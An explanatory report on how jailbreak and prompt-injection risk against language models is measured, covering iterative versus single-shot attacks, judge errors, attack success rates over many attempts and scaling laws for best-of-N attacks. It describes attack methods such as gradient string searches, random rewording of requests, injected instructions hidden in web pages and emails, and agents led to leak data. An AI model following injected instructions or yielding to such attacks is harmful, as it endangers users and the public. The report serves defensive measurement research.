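# Iterative attacks on language models: why they are hard to bound and how exposure to them is measured

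## Language models, their safeguards and the people who attack them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their developers try to prevent harmful output, such as instructions for making weapons, and harmful actions, since many models can now also send email, run code or edit files. Anything that serves to prevent either is a safeguard. People attack safeguards out of curiosity, for research, for a bounty or to cause harm. Much of this is trial and error, in which they send a message, read the response and try another. This makes the risk hard to measure, because the result depends on how long the tester kept trying and what the tester counted.

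### Why one request can get two different replies

A language model builds its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If the tokens that open a refusal have a combined probability of 98% after some forbidden request, about one reply in fifty will open some other way, and the rest of that reply will build on its opening.

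A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, which ought to make every reply to the same input identical, but in practice the replies often differ. According to Anthropic's *Method*, a documentation page for programmers who use the company's Claude models, the default temperature is 1.0, and even 0.0 does not make results fully deterministic. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause mainly to server load. A server handles many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up long lists of numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change the reply when two tokens are almost equally probable.

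Customers can only partly control this. Some services let them fix the "seed" of the random draw, and Cohere's *predictable outputs* says that the same seed will produce the same tokens, at least until the company updates the model. Other services have removed the controls. For example, the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores.

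*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how consistently models refuse the same request. It put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each (five seeds at each of four temperatures). Another model sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests. Even at temperature zero it changed for 5 to 12%, though some of those changes came from the model doing the sorting. The rate also varied widely by topic. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, labels were unstable for 89% of the requests about copyrighted text and for none of those about self-harm. The models tested had 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for the much larger commercial ones.

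### Layers of safeguard

Developers usually combine several safeguards. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sort defences by the stage at which they act. The first stage is training, in which the developer adjusts the model until it usually refuses harmful requests. An input guard, typically a separate program, screens the user's message before the model receives it. Input modification changes the message, for instance by adding a standing instruction about safety. Some defences intervene in the model's computation while it generates the reply, and others revise the finished reply. An output guard reads the request and reply together and blocks the exchange if it looks harmful. Luo and Han tested various combinations of 19 attacks and 15 defences and found that no defence was best in every case, which is a reason to use several together. However, each filter can also block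 harmless requests or spoil good answers.

The company that runs a service can also limit accounts and tools. Anthropic's *Release Notes* for August 2025 mention that customers whose use rises sharply may get an error instead of a reply. The entry is about traffic and does not mention safety, but such a limit also slows down attacks that need thousands of messages. Tool limits matter most for agents, which are models that act through other software. An email assistant that must ask its user before sending anything can do less damage after a successful attack than one that sends freely.

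Tests of the bare model and of the whole service can therefore give very different results, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which one the tester attacked.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two problems by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer. Suppose a shop's chat assistant is meant to discuss only the shop's products. A customer asks for a limerick and is refused, then asks for a product description in five rhyming lines and gets the limerick. Nobody is hurt, but the customer has got round a restriction that the developer meant to enforce.

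In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user by placing instructions in something the model will read. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a line telling any AI system to print one particular word and nothing else. The user then gets that word instead of a summary. Nasr and colleagues used a goal of this sort, a fixed and harmless target phrase, to test one defence. An attacker could use the same method to tell the model to forward the user's private files. The attacker does not need an account with the service, only a way to get text in front of the model. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) lists support tickets, emails and web pages as ways to do this.

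Luo and Han follow OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, in treating jailbreaks as one form of prompt injection. Others use "prompt injection" more narrowly, to exclude jailbreaks. The narrower use is more helpful for thinking about risk because the two attacks harm different people in different ways. A jailbreak mostly produces content that is dangerous to the public, while an injection harms the particular person whose assistant has read a page containing malicious instructions.

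### What the attacker can see

Attackers also differ in how much of the system is open to them, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels.

An attacker with full, or "white-box", access has the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and can calculate how each change to the input would shift the output. Anyone who downloads an open model such as Llama or Gemma has this access. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) argues that guards placed before and after the model can help even against such attackers. This is true when someone else runs the model, but an attacker who runs a private copy can leave the guards out.

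At the middle level, the attacker sends inputs and receives replies together with probabilities. Some commercial services have offered this. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), for example, describes an OpenAI interface that returned the log-probability of the most likely token. An attacker can use probabilities to detect that a change of wording has lowered the chance of a refusal from, say, 99% to 90%, even though the text of the reply will usually look the same. The adaptive attacker in *Antares-Smaug* works at this level, trying many strings and keeping the best.

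At the lowest level of access, an attacker sees only the model's replies, as an ordinary user of a chat service does. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three of Anthropic's models with this access. It limits attackers less than it may seem. The survey *SoK* (2026) allows them to practise on a substitute model, and *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt injection and the misuse of tools among the serious attacks on agents that require no further access.

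### Attempts, queries and judges

A query is one message sent to the target system. A turn is one user message and the reply to it within a conversation. An attempt is one complete try at the attacker's goal, however many messages it takes, so a ten-turn conversation aimed at one forbidden answer is ten queries and one attempt. The attack budget is the amount the attacker may use, measured in attempts, queries, hours, computation or money.

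The number of attempts a study records can be far smaller than the number of queries behind them. Nasr and colleagues point out that GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a request, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each. That is 256,000 queries for a 20-token string. A researcher may then send the finished string once and record one attempt. In Franco's tables, too, one attempt can be an entire search, in which an attacking model builds a tree of prompts and drops the weak branches.

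A judge must then decide whether an attempt succeeded. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and the choice can reverse a result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages with little training text. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successes, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 final replies from one target model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. For an attack based on nested fiction, the same scoring model counted 56 successes in 150 cases, while a trained classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels to show which judge was closer to the truth, but a reported success rate of zero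 may result from the choice of judge.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put the effect into a formula. Let α be the true success rate with one attempt per goal, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate a tester should expect to record is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

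In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected measured rates are 60% for one and 46% for the other. These figures would fit a judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first system, but catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the second. Overall accuracy does not show this difference. A judge can also apply a useless criterion with perfect accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example "the reply contains the word hibiscus".

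One way to check whether an attack really succeeded is to have several models judge the reply. Franco sent every apparent success to five models from different companies and counted it only if at least four agreed that the reply was harmful. 15.5% of the apparent successes met this standard for one attack on Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 93.8% for a different attack on Claude Fable 5.1.

### One set of results, several success rates

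The usual summary of a test is the attack success rate, or ASR. The name suggests a share of attacks, but as Chouldechova and colleagues stress, it is normally a share of goals, and a goal counts as reached if enough of the attempts at it succeed, where "enough" is usually one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, write ASR@N for the expected share of goals that an attacker reaches at least once within N attempts. In symbols, let s(i, j) be 1 if the judge counts attempt j at goal i as a success, and 0 if not. With K goals, ASR@N is the expected value of

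(1/K) × Σᵢ max( s(i, 1), …, s(i, N) ).

Here is a made-up test with three goals and four attempts at each, all drawn in the same way.

| Goal | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Reached within four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fail | fail | success | fail | yes |
| B | fail | success | fail | success | yes |
| C | fail | fail | fail | fail | no |

Two of the three goals fell at least once, so the test puts ASR@4 at 67%. For ASR@1 the best estimate uses all twelve attempts, since any of them could have been the only one: three successes in twelve, or 25%. A tester who had stopped after the first column would have reported 0%. (The averaging is sound only because the attempts are alike. In an iterative attack the fourth attempt builds on the replies to the first three, and the columns are no longer interchangeable.)

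Published success rates differ in what they count and how many tries they allow. Franco reports a rate of 0.17% per attempt for a family of six fixed disguises tried on Claude Opus 4.8, based on 80 successes in 46,956 attempts. Those attempts covered 7,826 goals, so if each success fell on a different goal, the share of goals reached within six attempts would be 1.0%, six times as high. Chouldechova and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which a research team reported 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG. The team's method had 392 replies per goal in which to find a success, while GCG had one, so these percentages don't show which attack is better.

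All four attempts at goal C failed, which may mean that the safeguards hold there or that a fifth attempt would have worked. Nguyen and colleagues faced the same uncertainty when they sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. With one reply per request, none of their judges found a success. With 100 replies per request, the scoring model counted half of the 50 goals as reached, and one researcher who read through the replies put the figure at roughly 42%. The first result was accurate, but it was a poor guide to what a patient user would get. This raises the question of what a tester who saw no successful attack can conclude about an attacker who keeps trying.

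## How a single-shot exploit differs from an iterative attack

How an iterative attack differs from a single-shot exploit depends on how the attacker keeps trying. An attacker who sends the same message a hundred times relies on randomness in the model's replies. One who rewrites the message after reading each refusal may end up with a far more effective message than the first. A test that covers one of these attackers can miss the other.

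### Four kinds of attack

Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be the inputs an attacker sends, and r₁, r₂, r₃ the replies.

A single-shot exploit consists of a single input, x₁. The attacker prepares it in advance and delivers it once, and it either works or fails. An example is a line hidden in a web page for any AI assistant that reads it.

In repeated sampling, the attacker makes many attempts in the same way, looking at the replies at least to know when to stop, but not using them to choose the next message. In the simplest version, the attacker sends one message over and over. In another, the attacker draws each message at random from a collection of disguises.

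In an iterative attack, each new attempt depends on the replies to earlier ones. If xᵢ is the i-th attempt and rᵢ is the model's reply to it, then x₃ is a function of x₁, r₁, x₂ and r₂, so a different r₂ could have led to a different x₃.

In a scripted conversation, the attacker writes the messages x₁, x₂ and x₃ beforehand and sends them in order regardless of the model's replies, so it is not an iterative attack even though it has several turns. The model reads the whole conversation before each reply, so its third reply, r₃, may well depend on its second, r₂, but x₃ does not.

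*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, draws the same distinction. It calls a jailbreak dynamic if it involves an iterative search against the target, whether the search uses the target's replies or its internal workings, and static otherwise. The report's collection includes six follow-up messages for use after the target's first answer. Some refer to that answer, for instance by asking for more detail, but all six count as static because their wording is the same whatever the answer was. A jailbreak written by a language model is also static if the model rewrites the request once, without seeing how the target responds.

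Nasr and colleagues call attackers "adaptive" when they fit their method to a particular defence, which they can do without iterating. For example, an attacker could read a published description of a filter and write one message to suit it. Someone who runs a standard search program unchanged against a new defence is iterating but not adapting. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers who test their own defences with search attacks typically do only this.

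The table compares the four cases. Single-shot exploits have two rows because they behave differently against ordinary software and against language models.

| Case | Is success certain? | Does the next input depend on the last reply? | Can one repair close the hole? | Can the attacker reuse the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot exploit, ordinary software | Often | There is no next input | Usually, by correcting the faulty code | Yes, until the repair |
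| Single-shot exploit, language model | No | There is no next input | It can block the text, but rarely every variant | Yes, with some failures |
| Repeated sampling | No | No | Only if it makes success very unlikely on every attempt | Partly, since the message that worked may be no better than the ones that failed |
| Scripted conversation | No | No | It can block the script, but rarely every variant | Yes, with some failures |
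| Iterative attack | No | Yes | It can block the finished input, but the search can start again | Often the finished input, and also the search method |

Ordinary software usually takes the same steps when it receives the same input, so an exploit that worked yesterday will probably work today. Against a language model, even a fixed text has only some probability of success. *SoK* builds this into its definition of a prompt injection. The attacker looks for the text x that makes

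p(x) = Pr[the judge counts the reply to x as a success]

as large as possible. This also shows what separates the two kinds of persistence. An attacker who repeats one message leaves p(x) where it is and takes more draws. An iterative attacker tries to find a different x with a higher p(x).

Attackers who plant text for an assistant to find also can't be sure that the assistant will ever open the page. McHugh (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* that the text must be relevant enough to somebody's task for the system to retrieve it.

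### Propose, score, select, update

A good x is hard to find by luck. *SoK* calculates that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ different texts of 50 tokens, which is too many to try, and nearly all random tries will fail. Even people trying to write a working injection mostly fail. *SoK* found that only about 2% of the distinct entries in two public competitions achieved their goal.

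Iterative attackers do better by learning from earlier tries. Nasr and colleagues describe a four-step loop that most such attacks share. The attacker proposes one or more candidate inputs, scores how close each came to the goal and selects the most promising. The attacker then updates the candidate, a pool of candidates or the attack method, so that the next proposals have a better starting point. Scoring matters because most early candidates fail, and the attacker needs to know which failures came closest.

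Nasr and colleagues describe four versions of this loop:

- In a gradient attack, a program with access to the model's weights calculates which changes of token would make the forbidden reply more likely. It tries these replacements, often at one position at a time, and keeps the best. GCG works like this.
- In a reinforcement-learning attack, the proposer is itself a language model. In the version that Nasr and colleagues built, it sends a candidate, sees the target's response and a score, and writes a new candidate, for five rounds. They ran 32 such sessions for each sample, or 160 candidates, and used the scores to adjust the attacking model's weights. The attacker therefore comes away with a better-trained attacking model as well as a list of inputs that worked.
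- A search attack leaves the attacking model's weights alone and stores its progress in a database. One language model writes variations on earlier candidates, another comments on them and gives each a number, and the program picks some of the more promising ones as material for the next round.
- Human attackers follow the same steps less formally. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with 40 challenges, over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors typed in a text, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and learned from an automatic check whether they had tricked it. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so people had a reason to keep shortening texts that already worked.

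Nasr and colleagues used iterative attacks to get past 12 published defences, most of them in over 90% of cases. They argue that a defence is not robust if any version of an iterative attack defeats it.

The gradient version is not a perfect fit for the definition of an iterative attack, because the program can work from the model's internal numbers without reading a reply. It still makes sense to treat the attack as iterative, because the program uses those numbers as it would use a reply, basing each step on how the target responded to the last.

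### Hard cases from ordinary software

People search for flaws in software as well as in language models. Nasr and colleagues mention fuzzing and password cracking as exceptions to the rule that new attacks on software come mainly from human ingenuity. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. The simplest fuzzing is repeated sampling. More advanced fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reached and build new inputs from those that reached somewhere new, which is the same loop as above. Password cracking is closer to a script, because a program works through a list of likely passwords and a wrong guess rules out only that password.

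These searches often find something completely reliable. A correct password, for example, works every time until its owner changes it. But reliability does not separate software from language models either, because some software exploits succeed only by chance. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more data into a stretch of memory than it can hold, and the excess overwrites something that controls the program. Many operating systems now load programs at random places in memory, so an exploit that has to guess an address fails whenever the guess is wrong. Other exploits depend on two events happening in the right order within a fraction of a second. In both cases, an attacker may have to run the same exploit many times.

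The difference is clearer in how each is repaired. A buffer overflow usually comes from particular lines of code that fail to check the length of the data. Once a programmer adds the check, every exploit that relied on those lines stops working, including those nobody has found yet. A language model developer who learns of a jailbreak has no such lines to correct. The developer can train the model to refuse that input or filter it out, but a reworded version may still work.

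Timm and colleagues rarely copied published jailbreaks word for word. They expected exact copies to work badly because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, but the underlying technique often survives the patch. They took 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and usually wrote their own versions. These techniques could be combined in over 100 million ways, even with restrictions on which ones could go together. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes patching as ongoing work for similar reasons. The company uses reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent so that it can patch them before criminals use them.

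### Finding an attack and using it

A universal jailbreak seems to belong to two of the four cases at once. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it has a success rate above 75% in at least one of five domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. An attacker who has one can use it like a single-shot exploit, by inserting a new request and sending it. Up to a quarter of requests may still fail, but the attacker doesn't need to adjust anything between them. However, somebody had to find the jailbreak first, which may have taken thousands of tries.

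Attacks that Timm and colleagues call static can also result from a long search. For their tests, the researchers assembled 1,000 combinations at random, asked an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems in order to test them) to put together another 500, and checked which ones worked. No combination changed in response to the target, but testing random combinations from a large pool was still a search by repeated sampling. The red-teamer drew on experience of what tends to work, and so relied on earlier trial and error against other models.

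It therefore helps to record the finding of an attack separately from its use. The record of finding it would include the queries, money and access the search needed. The record of using it would include the chance of success on each try, the range of requests and systems on which the attack works, and the number of times anyone can use it before the vulnerability is fixed. *SoK* makes a similar separation when it classifies prompt injections by how the text is built and leaves out how the attacker arrived at it, since a person, a genetic algorithm or a gradient method could all produce the same kind of text.

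A simple formula shows how the two fit together. Suppose that finding an attack costs F, that each use costs u and succeeds with probability p, and that the attacker gets to use it m times. Dividing the total cost by the expected number of successes gives

cost per success = (F + m × u) / (m × p).

Suppose an attack costs $1,000 to find and 10 cents per use, and has an 80% chance of success each time. If the attacker uses it once, the cost per success is about $1,250. With ten uses it falls to about $125, and with a thousand uses to $1.38. A quick repair is therefore valuable even if attackers can later find a replacement, because it limits how many times they can use each attack and makes them pay for another search.

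Prompt injections can make m very large. As McHugh notes, one poisoned document can affect every system that reads it, with no further effort from the attacker. An injection that reaches the victim as a single-shot exploit can also be the result of a long search by the attacker, who may have practised on a private copy of the same assistant.

Testers can easily confuse the resources they need with those an attacker needs. Timm and colleagues left dynamic attacks out of the first version of their standard because each one needs a resource-intensive search against a live target. They explain that this is feasible for a handful of prompts but not for the full set of attacks and requests they wanted to cover. An attacker may need only one jailbreak that works on one model. The resources required are a good reason for testers to start with static attacks, but a weaker reason to expect attackers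 to do the same.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Software engineers have closed off SQL injection so thoroughly that it no longer matters how long an attacker searches. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website builds a command from the words "find the customer called" and whatever a visitor types into a box. A visitor can type something that ends the name and begins a new command, and the database will carry it out. The attack works because the visitor's data and the programmer's instructions arrive in one string of text.

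*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, not by getting better at spotting malicious input. The program first gives the database a command with a placeholder in it, which fixes the command's structure. It then supplies the visitor's text, which the database can treat only as a value for that placeholder. It makes no difference how the visitor words the text or how many versions they try. SQL has a strict grammar, so the database can always tell where the command ends and the value begins.

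Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. It resembles SQL injection because a recruiter's instruction to score a CV and any instruction hidden in the CV reach the model as one text. The NCSC once suggested that prompt injection might become the SQL injection of the future, according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), but David C argues that the comparison encourages developers to expect a complete fix. A language model doesn't treat instructions and data separately, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark the data or try to detect attacks, but all of these add a distinction that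 the underlying technology lacks. He is especially wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, since attackers can reword an attack in infinitely many ways.

Experiments support his description of current models. Chat services put tags around each stretch of text to mark it as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these tags create a boundary inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The classifier gave the passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% when the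 whole conversation was tagged as user text. The wrong tag made almost no difference because the style of the writing determined the result.

That was one conversation, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. They also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The success rate was 2% where the classifier detected the least confusion about who was speaking and 70% where it detected the most.

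These experiments tested existing models, so they cannot show that every future model will have the same weakness. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible for a whole class of models. Its argument has three parts. These models represent trusted and untrusted text in the same way, so they cannot reliably identify where a piece of text came from. Untrusted text also enters the computation that determines what the model does. And training on a finite number of examples cannot guarantee the right behaviour for the infinitely many ways of phrasing an instruction. The claim covers only models with no enforced separation between control and data, so a different architecture might escape it. It also rules out only perfect prevention and leaves open how rare successful attacks could become.

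Others find the comparison with SQL more useful. Responding to the NCSC, McHugh accepts that it is a poor guide to repairs but still uses it to describe attacks, because it helps analysts break an injection into parts and compare it with others. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) says the analogy has "real merit" and predicts that prompt injection, like SQL injection, will need an architectural fix, perhaps special tokens that mark where trusted text ends. Ye and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that tokens alone would be enough, since the tags they tested are already markers of this kind.

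Language models also pose a difficulty that databases don't. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) observes that the ability to follow instructions in ordinary language makes these models both useful and vulnerable. Suppose a user asks an assistant to deal with the requests in a colleague's email. The email is data, but the assistant is supposed to act on some of it. Forbidding the assistant to follow any instructions in an email would be safe, but it would make the assistant useless for this task.

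David C proposes that developers think of the model as a "confused deputy", an established term for a program with special authority that an attacker tricks into using it on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually fix a classical confused deputy by making it check whose authority it is using. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) explains that this fails for a language model because the model may choose different actions given identical inputs, with no guarantee that its choice is correct. A security argument therefore cannot depend on the model choosing correctly, and protection has to come from limits outside the model on what it can do. If the remaining risk is too high, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

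Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would do little to prevent jailbreaks, because the user's message is an instruction and the model still has to judge whether to follow it.

The NCSC's advice on monitoring depends on the difference between finding an attack and using it. David C expects attackers will usually have to hone their attack, so a company that logs its AI system's failed actions may notice an attacker early. This works when attackers develop the attack on the company's own system. An attacker who practised elsewhere, or copied a finished attack from a forum, may need only one message and leave no failed attempts.

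## How small failure rates add up over repeated attempts

An attacker can gain from persistence without learning anything from the replies. Suppose each attempt at some goal succeeds with probability p, which is also the rate at which the safeguards fail. Suppose too that p never changes and that the attempts are independent, so that one outcome gives no hint of the next. N failures in a row then have probability (1 − p)^N, and

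Pr[at least one success in N attempts] = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack whose chance of success on each attempt, p, is 1%. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400, although the last attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. For small p, the attacker reaches a 50% chance after roughly 0.7/p attempts, which is 70 attempts when p is 1% and 700 when it is 0.1%. Making the safeguards ten times more reliable therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That may discourage a person typing by hand, but a program can easily send 700 messages unless something limits the account.

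### When some goals are harder to reach than others

A test covers many goals, and p differs between them. Suppose half the goals have p = 20% and the other half 0.02%, so that the average is about 10%. Putting 10% into the formula gives a success rate above 99.9% after 100 attempts. In fact the attacker will have reached practically all of the easy goals and only 2% of the hard ones, or 51% overall. Averaging p first always errs in this direction. The correct method is to work out (1 − p)^N for each goal and then take the average:

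ASR@N = 1 − average over goals of (1 − p)^N.

To predict this average, a tester needs to know how p varies across the goals. Feng and colleagues assume that p follows a Beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The density at p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and the mean is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, many goals have p near 0, and this concentration increases as α gets smaller.

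With this assumption, the share of goals still unreached after N attempts is

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N × p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) dp / B(α, β),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α+β) is the constant that makes the density add up to 1. (Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole numbers.) The factor (1 − p)^N merges with (1 − p)^(β−1), so the integral has the same form as before with β + N in place of β. It equals B(α, β+N), and therefore

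1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)].

When N is large, the second bracket is close to N^(−α). This gives the scaling law that Feng and colleagues published in January 2026:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values they use in a simulation, ASR@1 is the mean, 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. The constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69. At N = 100, N^(−0.4) is 0.158, so about 27% of goals remain unreached and ASR@100 is about 73%. At N = 1,000, about 11% remain and ASR@1000 is about 89%. The table compares the exact values with those for a test in which every goal has p = 9.1%.

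| Attempts per goal | ASR if every goal has p = 9.1% | ASR if p varies (α = 0.4, β = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 89.4% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 95.8% |

The approximation is within half a percentage point of the exact value at 100 attempts, but at 10 attempts it gives 33% when the exact value is 41%. For small N, Feng and colleagues replace N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which removes nearly all of this error.

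The two columns differ because easy goals are reached early. Among the goals that have withstood 100 attempts, the average p is α/(α + β + 100), or 0.38%, compared with 9.1% among all goals at the start. After 1,000 failed attempts it is 0.04%. From then on, the attacker's progress depends almost entirely on how many goals have a tiny p, which α describes. Making ten times as many attempts cuts the unreached share by a factor of 2.5 when α = 0.4, and would cut it by a factor of 6.3 if α were 0.8. (In one passage, Feng and colleagues write that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite.) The last goals therefore take many more attempts to reach. In the worked example, an attacker needs about 1,200 attempts per goal to reach 90% of goals and about 6,600 to reach 95%.

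### Where the power law comes from

Researchers saw this pattern in experiments before they could explain it. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that makes random changes to a request, such as shuffling or capitalising letters, and sends new versions until one produces a harmful reply. With up to 10,000 versions per goal, it succeeded on 89% of goals with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to current ones. A more durable finding is that the success rate grew roughly as a power law in the number of versions tried, over several orders of magnitude.

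Much of this success was luck. For an earlier version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), the researchers sent each message that had worked 100 more times at temperature 1. The text messages produced harmful replies only about 30% of the time on average, from 15% on Gemini Pro to 46% on Claude Sonnet.

The power law was puzzling because the chance of still having failed at any one goal after N attempts should fall exponentially, as (1 − p)^N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the Best-of-N data on 159 harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection. They found exponential curves for the individual requests and a power law only in the average. They also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it does.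 A Beta distribution has this property with b = α, but so do several other distributions, so the power law alone doesn't show that p follows a Beta distribution.

Llama 3 8B was an exception in the Best-of-N data because its success rate rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack reached every goal on this model within the budget, so no group of extremely hard goals remained to slow the rise in the average.

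Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, turned this kind of exception into a more general law. Suppose that p never falls below some minimum, even for the hardest goals. They show that for large N the unreached share is then roughly

C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN),

where C is a constant, e^(−μ) is one minus the minimum p, and ν depends on how many goals lie near the minimum. If the minimum is zero, μ is zero too and only the power law remains. If the minimum is 0.1%, the exponential factor is 0.90 at 100 attempts, 0.37 at 1,000 and 0.00005 at 10,000. A tester who stopped at 100 would hardly notice it, while an attacker who continued to 10,000 would reach practically every goal.

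In their experiments, plain requests to open models produced slow, power-law growth. When they added character strings found by automated search, growth on weaker models became exponential. They call these strings prompt injections, but because the user adds them, they count as jailbreaks in this report. On a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, growth stayed close to a power law even under attack. They conclude that the type of growth depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

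Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed power law and this reading of the exponential. A test has a finite number of goals, so after enough attempts the attacker has reached nearly all of them except the hardest. The overall curve then depends only on that goal, whose own curve is exponential. The exponential could therefore come from the size of the test set. To check, Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests and recalculated the curve for random subsets. Each subset followed the common curve until only its hardest request mattered, which happened later in larger subsets. The result doesn't rule out a real minimum in the experiments of Halder and colleagues, but an exponential drop in a test of a few hundred goals is weak evidence for one.

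Biroli also found that the exponent changes with the number of attempts. On one small language model, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. He proposes that p follows a roughly log-normal distribution across goals, which has fewer extremely hard goals than a Beta distribution. When fitted to at most 100 variations of each request, the log-normal law predicted the share of unreached goals up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta law was off by a factor of 1.7 on one language model and 1.9 on another. On the first of these, the two laws were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so the choice between them matters mainly for forecasts well beyond that number.

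The evidence for Biroli's version comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of it comes from one form of attack, which adds random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model. A second test, which changed characters at random, showed the same structure. His model doesn't cover iterative attacks.

### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Running thousands of attempts for every goal is expensive, so Feng and colleagues built a forecasting method, SABER, on their scaling law. A tester makes n attempts at each goal, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make these counts most probable. The forecast then starts from the success rate observed at n:

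ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

If ASR@100 is 73.6% and α is 0.4, the remaining 26.4% shrinks to 10.5% (26.4% × 0.398) after 1,000 attempts, so the forecast ASR@1000 is 89.5%.

SABER was tested on the same 159 HarmBench requests in twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each combination, 10,000 real attempts were made per request. SABER was given only 100 of them, and its forecast of ASR@1000 was compared with the true value. The baseline method estimated p separately for each request and put it into the formula for repeated attempts. Its average error was 12.04 percentage points, because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimate of zero, and the formula then predicts that it will never succeed. SABER's average error across the paper's twelve results is 1.66 points, which matches the abstract, but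 the introduction gives 1.25.

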